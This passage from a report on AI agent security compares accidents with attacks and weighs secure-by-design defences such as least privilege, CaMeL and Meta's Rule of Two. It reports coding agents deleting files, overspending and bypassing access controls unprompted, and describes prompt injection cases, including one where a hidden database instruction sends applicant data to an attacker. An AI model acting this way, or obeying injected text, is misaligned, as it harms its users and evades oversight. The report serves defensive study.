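Simulation may also have introduced error, since most of the rebuilt incidents ran in the researchers' own software rather than in a commercial product. The researchers checked ten destructive incidents in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same incident, in which the agent deleted files after copying empty placeholders for them. The same models had similar results in the researchers' software, with 3 and 4 harmful sessions. This suggests that the simulation is realistic for this kind of accident, but the check didn't cover the browser, email and payment incidents.

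The count of 62 accidents also depends on labels assigned by AI models. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the first labels, and its labels matched on whether an attacker was involved for 66 of them. Even if all six mismatches were attacks mislabelled as accidents, 56 of the 72 incidents would still be accidents. The exact causes are less certain, because those labels matched for only 55 incidents.

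Undetected attacks could change the picture more, because victims are more likely to miss a stolen password than a deleted database. Adding just 52 undetected attacks that did real harm would bring the number of attacks in the catalogue level with the 62 accidents. Attempts are common. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 15,300 confirmed injections from a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses. Most of these may have hurt nobody, since website owners also use hidden instructions to protect their content or identify bots. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that developers directing their own agents are a dominant source of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub. Undetected attacks would also have to outnumber unreported accidents to shift the balance, and the 547 coding failures suggest that there are many unreported accidents.

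Even a complete count would treat a deleted photo folder and a break-in at a large company as one incident each. Kumar and colleagues also give a malware campaign a single record, however many victims it had. Suppose that 71 of the 72 incidents cost $10,000 each and one attack cost $10 million. Attacks would then account for 14% of the incidents but 94% of the losses, and a defence that stopped every accident would have prevented most of the incidents but only 6% of the losses. No loss figures exist for the real catalogue, so its split between accidents and attacks can't settle which deserves more spending.

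### Limits on access work against both

By the Texas A&M count, a perfect defence against attackers would have prevented at most 10 of the 72 incidents with real harm, so the term "exploit" does not cover most of the harm recorded there. In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, attacks make up a little over half of the harmful cases. This strengthens the argument for defending against attackers, but such a defence would still leave many accidents.

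Wrong targets and unchecked authority together account for 44 of the 72 incidents, or 61%. For both, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recommends least privilege, which includes keeping live credentials in an account the agent can't use and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands. So 44 is a reasonable first guess at how many incidents known measures would have prevented or reduced. It is probably too high, because the researchers did not check whether each operator could have afforded the measure or whether the task could still have been done with it in place.

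Some tasks require dangerous permissions. An assistant that tidies a mailbox has to be able to delete mail, so least privilege alone won't stop it from deleting an important message. The designer could send deleted mail to a folder from which the owner can recover it for a month. The assistant would still make the mistake, but the mistake would do much less harm.

A limit also has to hold when the agent tries to get around it. Al Hasan and Biswas found 100 cases in which coding agents bypassed access controls, lists of banned actions or other boundaries during ordinary work, without being told to. If an agent can get past a restriction while trying to fix a bug, an attacker who controls the agent probably can too.

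A simple spending limit could have prevented one of the incidents in the study. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. Without checking how much data there was, the agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. If the cloud account had required the owner's approval for any order above $100 a month, the agent could not have bought the database on its own, and neither could an attacker who had taken control of it.

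## What is the evidence from software that building security in works?

Few researchers have tested design measures on AI agents, but engineers have been adding them to ordinary software for half a century. Much of what they have learned is expert advice, and the best-known economic argument for following it is weak. Microsoft and Google provide stronger evidence because both counted their security flaws before and after changing how they wrote software.

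### From eight principles to a government pledge

Least privilege and complete mediation both appear in a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the tutorial's list of eight principles grew out of Saltzer's work on Multics, an early computer system that served many users at once. The other six are:

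- *economy of mechanism*: keep the design small enough for people to inspect line by line, since ordinary use won't reveal a hidden way in;
- *fail-safe defaults*: refuse access unless a rule allows it;
- *open design*: depend on secret keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of how the system works;
- *separation of privilege*: require two keys, which different people can hold, as for a bank's safe-deposit box;
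- *least common mechanism*: minimise the parts that all users share and depend on;
- *psychological acceptability*: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Several of these principles are meant for mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose an administrator forgets to write a rule for the payroll file. If the system refuses access by default, the payroll clerk can't open the file and soon complains. Otherwise, everyone can read it and probably nobody complains.

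Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems of the day and had succeeded every time. Saltzer and Schroeder drew on experience and did not measure whether systems that followed the principles had fewer break-ins. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" and that a designer who violates one should review that part of the system carefully.

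Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, concludes that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". The record of modern software is therefore not a fair test of all eight design principles.

By 2023 the US government wanted software companies to take on more of this work. Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI), complained in a speech that year that people had come to accept technology that is "dangerous by design", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In April CISA and its partners published their Secure by Design guidance. Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)* lists its three principles for software companies: take ownership of customers' security outcomes, embrace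 "radical transparency and accountability", and build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals. CISA was mainly telling executives that security was their responsibility, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder had told engineers what to build.

In May 2024, CISA announced that 68 software manufacturers had signed a voluntary pledge with seven goals. One goal in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others, according to ExecutiveGov's *68 Software Companies Sign CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge; Jen Easterly Quoted*, are to reduce whole classes of vulnerability, get customers to install more patches and let the public test products for flaws. The companies promised only a good-faith effort. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* notes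 that the goals are not legally binding and that CISA would have little recourse against a company that pursued only the goals it liked.

Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports that 367 companies had signed the pledge by June 2026, but that number measures willingness to sign, not results. The signatories write their own progress reports. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects them, with a disclaimer that the agency endorses none of the companies or products. Six months into the pledge, Jack Cable of CISA told The Record that it was helping companies make incremental improvements faster than before. He also said CISA would not remove signatories that fell behind. Researchers would need comparable flaw counts from signatories and similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024, to tell whether the pledge has reduced flaws.

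CISA still promotes the Secure by Design programme. In July 2026, one of its senior officials presented new guidance on reporting flaws as support for the programme (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In its October strategy, the agency promises more guidance on software security (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*).

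CISA's own data are less encouraging. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of known exploited flaws belong to "stubborn" types, meaning those on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) instead describes the 41.5% as types called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. Help Net Security is probably right, since it gives a separate figure for the older standard, under which three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as "unforgivable".

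Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. But the review covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, a period that ended only 16 months after the first companies signed. Attackers were probably exploiting a lot of software older than the pledge.

### Does a flaw cost 100 times more to fix after release?

Supporters of early security work often claim that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than at the start of a project. The claim goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976 and made it famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He used data from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW. The cost of a fix rose about 100-fold from the first phase to the last in large projects, but much less in small ones.

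Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced nearly every later citation of the effect back to that book or to related work by Boehm. They also checked a 2004 report on NASA projects, which listed nine "studies" of the cost of late fixes. Only Boehm's was based on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and the one with the steepest rise, 1,000-fold, gave no source for its numbers. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba have reported ratios of 117 and 137 for large projects, but they did not provide the raw data needed to check them.

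Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged the minutes they spent on each review or test, and the researchers divided that time by the number of defects fixed. This let them compare mistakes made at the same stage but caught at different times. The table gives the median time per fix at the earliest check and in system testing, when developers test the whole program near the end of a project.

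| Where the mistake arose | Earliest check | System testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.1 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

The time to fix a planning mistake rose from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 minutes in unit testing, when developers test components one at a time. This was the only increase in the study that passed the researchers' statistical tests. Fix times varied so much that the study could have missed a real doubling, but a 100-fold rise would have been obvious.

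All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, which was developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. Its users check their own work and each other's at every stage, so it may have prevented the kind of mistake that becomes expensive. The median project also lasted only 61 days, and Boehm himself had found a flatter curve for small projects.

A bigger problem for security is that the data stop at release. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve was already climbing steeply before release, so a real effect should have appeared in their projects too. That is a good argument about programmers' time, but once a product is on sale, its customers have to install the fix, and attackers can use the flaw until they do. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time to fully patch a known exploited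 flaw is 43 days, up from 32, and that only 26% of such flaws were fully fixed. A customer could lose millions during those 43 days, even though correcting the code might take a programmer the same 13 minutes before or after release.

Architectural flaws probably still become more expensive to fix the longer they are left. A programmer who forgot one permission check can add it in minutes. But if the designers gave every component the same administrator account, someone has to work out what access each component needs, create new accounts and retest everything that relied on the old one.

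Menzies and colleagues cite a million-line missile defence system on which design changes took about twice as much effort as changes to code and tests. That is far less than a 100-fold difference, and Boehm attributed this to the project's process, which dealt with architectural risks early. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may be too expensive to change. The NCSC's warning that mitigations become dramatically harder to add later is therefore more convincing for how a system divides its privileges than for a single bug.

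### Microsoft's counts before and after

In 2002, after several worms spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. Two years later, Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most of its products. Teams had to consider possible attacks during design, avoid programming functions that often caused flaws, run automated checks on their code and pass a final security review before release.

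Microsoft later published counts of the flaws that became public in the same length of time after each release:

| Earlier version | Later version | Period after release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP: 119 flaws | Windows Vista: 66 flaws | One year | 45% fewer |
| SQL Server 2000: 34 flaws | SQL Server 2005: 3 flaws | Three years | 91% fewer |

Microsoft did the counting and had an obvious interest in the result. It also compared different products from different years. Vista had new defences that made flaws harder to exploit and gave ordinary programs fewer privileges, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the development process from that of the new design.

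The number of public flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. More researchers were looking for flaws in 2007, Vista's first year, than in 2002, which would raise Vista's count. But few businesses had installed Vista by then, so attackers had less reason to study it. Differences in scrutiny are less likely to explain the drop for SQL Server because it is so large, but SQL Server is only one product.

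The process also left the most common kind of serious flaw in place. In 2019 Microsoft's security engineers reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were still memory-safety flaws. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker who triggers such an error may be able to run their own code. Reviews and tests find many of these errors, but programmers keep making new ones.

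### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust to prevent memory errors. Rust's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects most code that could cause such an error. The team left most of the old code as it was.

Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android's security, reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

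Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports that the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so their falling share was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that Android's total fell from about 293 flaws to 150, even though flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Memory-safe languages don't prevent those other kinds, such as a missing permission check.

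It may seem odd that flaws fell so quickly when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of those that remain are in new code. In its model, the density of flaws in code of age *t* is

*d(t) = d₀ × e^(−t/λ)*

where *d₀* is the density in new code and *λ* is the average lifetime of a flaw. If the average lifetime is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A large study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would make the difference 3.4 times. Either way, a company that stops adding memory errors can expect the old ones to dwindle.

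Help Net Security warns that eliminating memory-safety flaws often means rewriting large C and C++ programs, which can take years. But Google got much of the benefit by changing only how it wrote new code.

Google was measuring its own product, and there is no parallel version of Android that stayed with C++ for comparison. The team was also making its remaining C and C++ code safer, which Google says may have contributed to the fall. The number of reports also varies from year to year. It was unusually high in 2023, when the count of memory-safety flaws rose slightly even as their share fell.

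Comparing the languages directly avoids some of these problems. Google (2022) reported that nobody had yet found a memory-safety flaw in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. By 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one such flaw, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

One flaw is too few to calculate a precise ratio, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if another 49 flaws were hidden in the Rust code, it would have 10 per million lines, or 1% of the rate for C and C++.

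The one flaw was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Vander Stoep reports that Android's hardened memory allocator, which surrounds some blocks of memory with guard areas, would have stopped anyone from exploiting the flaw. He concludes that software written in memory-safe languages still needs other defences.

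Safer code has not slowed Android's developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but the teams may have used the two languages for different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out what Google spent on training and tools.

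### How prepared statements remove SQL injection

SQL injection is easier to follow than a memory error, and programmers can prevent it without changing language. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by email address. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '` + what the visitor typed + `'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, so the database receives this:

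`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the website shows the attacker every customer's orders.

If the programmer patched this form by rejecting apostrophes, a customer whose address contains one couldn't use it. The patch also wouldn't protect a form that expects an order number, where `5 OR 1=1` works without any apostrophes. Every form would need its own patch, and each patch could be wrong.

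With a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, the programmer first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the visitor's text, so it searches for a customer whose address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type.

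A small calculation shows why removing the whole class is better than patching each case. Suppose an application has 1,000 database queries, programmers make this mistake in 1% of them, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. Each query then has a 0.2% chance of keeping a flaw. An attacker needs only one, and the chance that at least one remains is

*1 − 0.998^1,000 ≈ 86%*

Now suppose the company gives its programmers a database library that accepts only prepared statements, and allows exceptions for 20 unusual queries. At the same error rates, the chance that a flaw remains falls to about 4%. The reviewers also have only 20 queries to check, so they can be more thorough.

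Some exceptions are hard to avoid, because a prepared statement can fill in a value but not the name of a table or column. If a visitor can choose how to sort a list, for example, the website should pick the column name from a fixed set.

Google calls its version of this approach Safe Coding. It builds security rules into the programming language, libraries and automated checks that developers use. It had already succeeded against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser. Help Net Security adds that removing a whole class of flaws also removes those that nobody has discovered yet. A patch can't do that, because someone has to find the flaw first.

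### Why SQL injection persists

A hacker magazine described SQL injection in 1998, when prepared statements, a defence against it, were already available. Agilicus' *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities* notes that SQL injection is still on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. In 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

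MITRE's ranking is based on reported flaws, and there is far more software now than in 1998, so SQL injection could have become much rarer per program and still be near the top. But if a good fix were enough, SQL injection should be almost gone by now.

SQL injection persists partly because the unsafe method still works. Databases accept a command that a programmer has joined together from pieces of text, and the website behaves normally until someone attacks it. A beginner who copies an old example sees the right results and has no reason to suspect a problem. By contrast, Rust's compiler refuses to build most code with a memory error, so the programmer has to deal with the error before anyone can use the program.

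Old code is another reason. A company whose website has worked for fifteen years may no longer employ anyone who understands its queries, and changing them could break something that customers use. Google's model offers less reassurance here than for Android, because old flaws become rarer only when people find and fix them, and a small company's ordering system gets much less attention than a phone operating system with a large security team.

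Android also had a single owner that could choose the language for new code, train its programmers and pay for the tools. Nobody has that authority over all websites, so thousands of companies have to make the same decision separately. Many of them would bear only part of the cost of a theft from their customers, which weakens their incentive to spend on prevention. Customers also remain exposed until they install a vendor's fix. In CISA's review, most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws, not from sophisticated attackers with new ones.

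In its review, CISA attributes the survival of these flaws to organisational culture and poor adoption of Secure by Design. It also encourages buyers to ask vendors which classes of flaw they have eliminated and to make security a condition of the contract. For SQL injection, a buyer could ask whether the vendor's tools reject any query that a programmer has built by joining text. A vendor that only trains its programmers to use prepared statements still depends on every one of them remembering.

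## Which security principles carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

A buyer can ask for database software that refuses any query built by joining text, but nobody can sell an equivalent for AI agents, because a language model receives only joined text. Methods for running untrusted programs carry over better because they don't depend on what happens inside the model. Researchers have used them to build agents that stop nearly every attack in tests, though these agents finish fewer tasks.

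### Why a language model has no prepared statements

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may follow it. If the system passed the same CV to a database through a prepared statement, the database could never run the hidden line as a command.

Engineers have separated instructions from data in other systems. An operating system can mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it much harder for an attacker to send a program some text and have that text run as code. Fixes like this work because some part of the machine already handles instructions differently from data, and a language model has no such part.

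David C fears that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself with language models. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting against such attacks, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites, though its place on MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses suggests that this is optimistic. Developers now adding language models to their products have no complete fix like the one that was available for SQL injection.

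Completely separating instructions from data might not be desirable for an agent. A shop's website never needs to run a command that a visitor types, but an agent learning to use an unfamiliar program has to read the manual and do what it says. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that developers would still need a way to decide which instructions in a document the agent may follow. Attackers can also do harm with data alone, such as a forged invoice with the wrong bank account number.

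### Treating the model as an untrusted program

In an operating system, a program must go through the kernel, the system's core, to open a file or use the network. The kernel checks each request against a set of rules, whether or not the program is trustworthy. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to AI agents. The software that runs the agent acts as the kernel, the model is the untrusted program, and its tool calls are the requests.

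Security engineers call the part of a system that permits or refuses requests a reference monitor. It belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping this base small, so that attackers have few targets, and building it to withstand attacks by the model itself.

Least privilege carries over easily when the agent's job is fixed. David C cites a simple version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what its owner would let the stranger do, so it could no longer search the owner's private files.

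Complete mediation is harder because an agent's tools work at many levels. An operating system can detect that an agent is opening a network connection, but not whether the message is the one the user asked for. The email tool can check this, but not what the agent does through a command line. Developers need checks at both levels, and a gap between them can let a forbidden action through.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents that people install on their own computers and extend with add-ons. One was OpenClaw, which has had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, 46 of them rated high or critical. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. They also ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the checks. The researchers conclude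 that well-known operating system techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of what these agents do is insecure by design.

Reviewing code before installing it carries over poorly to AI agents. A reviewer can read a conventional program and work out what it will do. Many agent add-ons, called skills, are mainly written descriptions of how to reach a goal, and the model chooses which tools to use at run time. The same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or conversation, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the text still doesn't know what the agent will do.

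### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known attempt to build these principles into an agent. It develops an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

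Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the new system with an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

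```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(document, address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and calls the tools. It labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries the notes' label. Before running a tool, the interpreter passes the values and their labels to a policy, a small piece of code that returns "allow" or "deny".

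An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward every file to him. The instruction may well affect the output of the quarantined model, but that model can only return a name or an address, and the program has no line of code that forwards files.

The attacker might instead replace Bob's address with his own. The program would run as planned and try to send him the document. The DeepMind researchers found this weakness in Willison's original design. CaMeL's policy can block the email because the attacker is not on the list of people who may read the document. If the address is merely unknown, the assistant can ask the user.

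A third attack would still work. If the attacker changes the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, Bob receives the wrong document, and no label shows that anything is wrong.

Like a prepared statement, the program is a command with gaps for data, and its structure is fixed before any untrusted text arrives. In CaMeL, the software around the models keeps instructions separate from data, so neither model has to tell them apart. The guarantee is slightly weaker than a database's because the program can contain conditions that depend on untrusted text. If the program books a call whenever the notes mention a deadline, an attacker can trigger the booking by adding a deadline to the notes.

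Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who has trouble with such rules himself even after two decades in application security.

### What the protection costs in finished tasks

CaMeL's task completion has varied a lot between tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested it with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The test was not fully independent because Ilia Shumailov worked on both this paper and the original CaMeL paper.

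Those figures reflect the effect of a fixed plan but not of the policies, which the researchers had switched off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in the banking section of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Full protection therefore probably lowers task completion by more than 21.6 points, although the drop would depend on how strict the policies are.

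*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Without CaMeL, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 71% of the ordinary tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 89%. The two papers used different set-ups, and the first had to adapt CaMeL to the test, so the 41-point gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. The first paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the 97 tasks but did not stop every attack.

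Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, a user might ask an assistant to book the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. If the message says the restaurant only takes bookings by phone, an ordinary agent can look up the number and call, but an agent with a fixed plan can't unless its plan already covers phone bookings.

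Blind planning can also cause accidents. In several of the maintenance tasks, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The plan continued because the model that wrote it never saw the substitution. The policies could still block a dangerous action based on the wrong data, but only if someone had written a rule for it. CaMeL's record against attackers therefore may not extend to accidents, which make up most of the harm in the Texas A&M catalogue.

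### When one agent gives orders to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to search a database and another to send messages. They asked it to message a colleague over Slack with a summary of all job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

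The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent inserted its summary, with the hidden instruction still in it, into the order it gave the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole order as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to its plan. The applicants' details went to the attacker, even though CaMeL was working as intended in all three agents.

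The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees, and keeps the labels attached. They then ran 949 attacks against each model in a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels as well |
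|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL probably reflects the model's weakness. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks either. On the maintenance tasks, the separate channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

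### Agents that can do less

A simpler approach is to give the agent less freedom. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by researchers from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich, proposes patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks (described in Willison, 2025). For example, a shop's customer service agent might only be able to look up an order, open a returns form or call a human. An attacker could still make it choose the wrong action, but could not make it email the customer list to anyone.

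*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, lists seven ways in which an agent can be more or less flexible: the data it reads, the sensitive information it can reach, who decides its sequence of steps, the actions it can take, its memory, its tools and its user interface. More flexibility in any of these generally gives attackers more opportunities.

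Meta's Rule of Two lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive access, and the ability to change something or send data out. It is much easier to apply than CaMeL because a developer can check it against a list of the agent's permissions and doesn't need to label data or write a policy for every tool. It is also cruder. It would stop an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can search private files from sending anything without supervision, even a reply that contains no private information. CaMeL could allow that reply.

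The rule applies to one session at a time, so it may not protect an agent that keeps memory between sessions. An attacker's text could enter the memory during a session without private data and influence a later session that has access to private data. The attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, one of the eleven described earlier, worked in a similar way. Developers who rely on the rule should therefore treat any memory that an outsider could have influenced as untrusted input.

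### Rules that are hard to write

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that some of the difficulties are unsolved research problems, such as how to change an agent's permissions to match its task. An Android app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. A general-purpose agent might plan a holiday in the morning and correct a tax return in the afternoon. If it keeps the permissions for both, it has more access than either task needs, but a user who had to set new permissions for every request would soon give up.

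*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes two systems in which a model writes the rules an agent must follow. Progent turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and conditions, then enforces that list for the rest of the task. DRIFT also derives its limits from trusted text. It isolates any instructions it finds in retrieved documents and checks later actions against those limits.

A model that writes the rules can make mistakes, and nobody can prove that its rules match what the user meant. But it writes them before it reads any hostile text, so an attacker can't influence them directly. That makes it safer than having a second model judge each action as it happens, because the second model would have to read text that the attacker may have written. Progent, one such rule-writing system, still let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks in the SecureClaw comparison, although it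 completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL.

Turning plain language into enforceable rules is difficult even without an attacker. Software can enforce the instruction "don't share sensitive data" only after someone has specified which data are sensitive and what counts as sharing. A home address is sensitive in a message to a stranger but necessary in an order to a delivery company. Nobody can directly check that the formal rule agrees with the written instruction on every decision the agent might face, because the instruction is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests restricting how people may phrase such instructions and developing translation methods that limit how far the rule can differ from the text.

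Information flow control has a problem called label explosion. When a model combines several pieces of text, nobody can tell which influenced its answer, so the safe choice is to give the answer all of their labels. An assistant that reads a tax return, a stranger's email and a recipe before writing a shopping list would have to label the list both private and untrusted. After a few more steps, nearly everything has every label, and the rules block either almost all actions or almost none. CaMeL reduces the problem by showing the quarantined model only the values each step needs.

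The researchers propose several ways to make labels more precise. A developer could measure how much information the answer contains about each input, or remove one input and see whether the agent's action changes. In the shopping example, removing the tax return would leave the list unchanged, which is evidence that the list doesn't need the "private" label. That test requires running the model again for each input, and an attacker might design text whose influence the test misses. Users can also grant exceptions, such as permission to send one figure from the tax return to an accountant, but somebody has to decide when an exception is safe.

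Label tracking is easy to get wrong even in ordinary code. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. For example, a program might set a marker to "rich" and then change it to "not rich" if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the marker, so it keeps its "public" label even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. To exploit this, an attacker would need to get the planning model to write such a program, which is hard if that model never reads the attacker's text. The gap therefore weakens CaMeL's guarantee more than its protection in practice.

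Garby and colleagues avoid such gaps with a small programming language. They proved its label tracking correct, using software to check each step of the proof. An agent they built in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks with its own protections on. This suggests that policy checks need not halve an agent's usefulness, though the test covered only banking tasks.

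### Would better-trained models be enough?

Some people expect better training to solve the problem without these added defenses, and the attack results above offer some support. Without CaMeL, more than a third of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none of the 949 succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 therefore prevented no successful attacks, and it reduced the number of tasks completed. A company that looked only at this test would reasonably leave CaMeL off.

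But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show it would resist stronger ones. People who can adapt their attacks do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation, and 8,648 succeeded. To count, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

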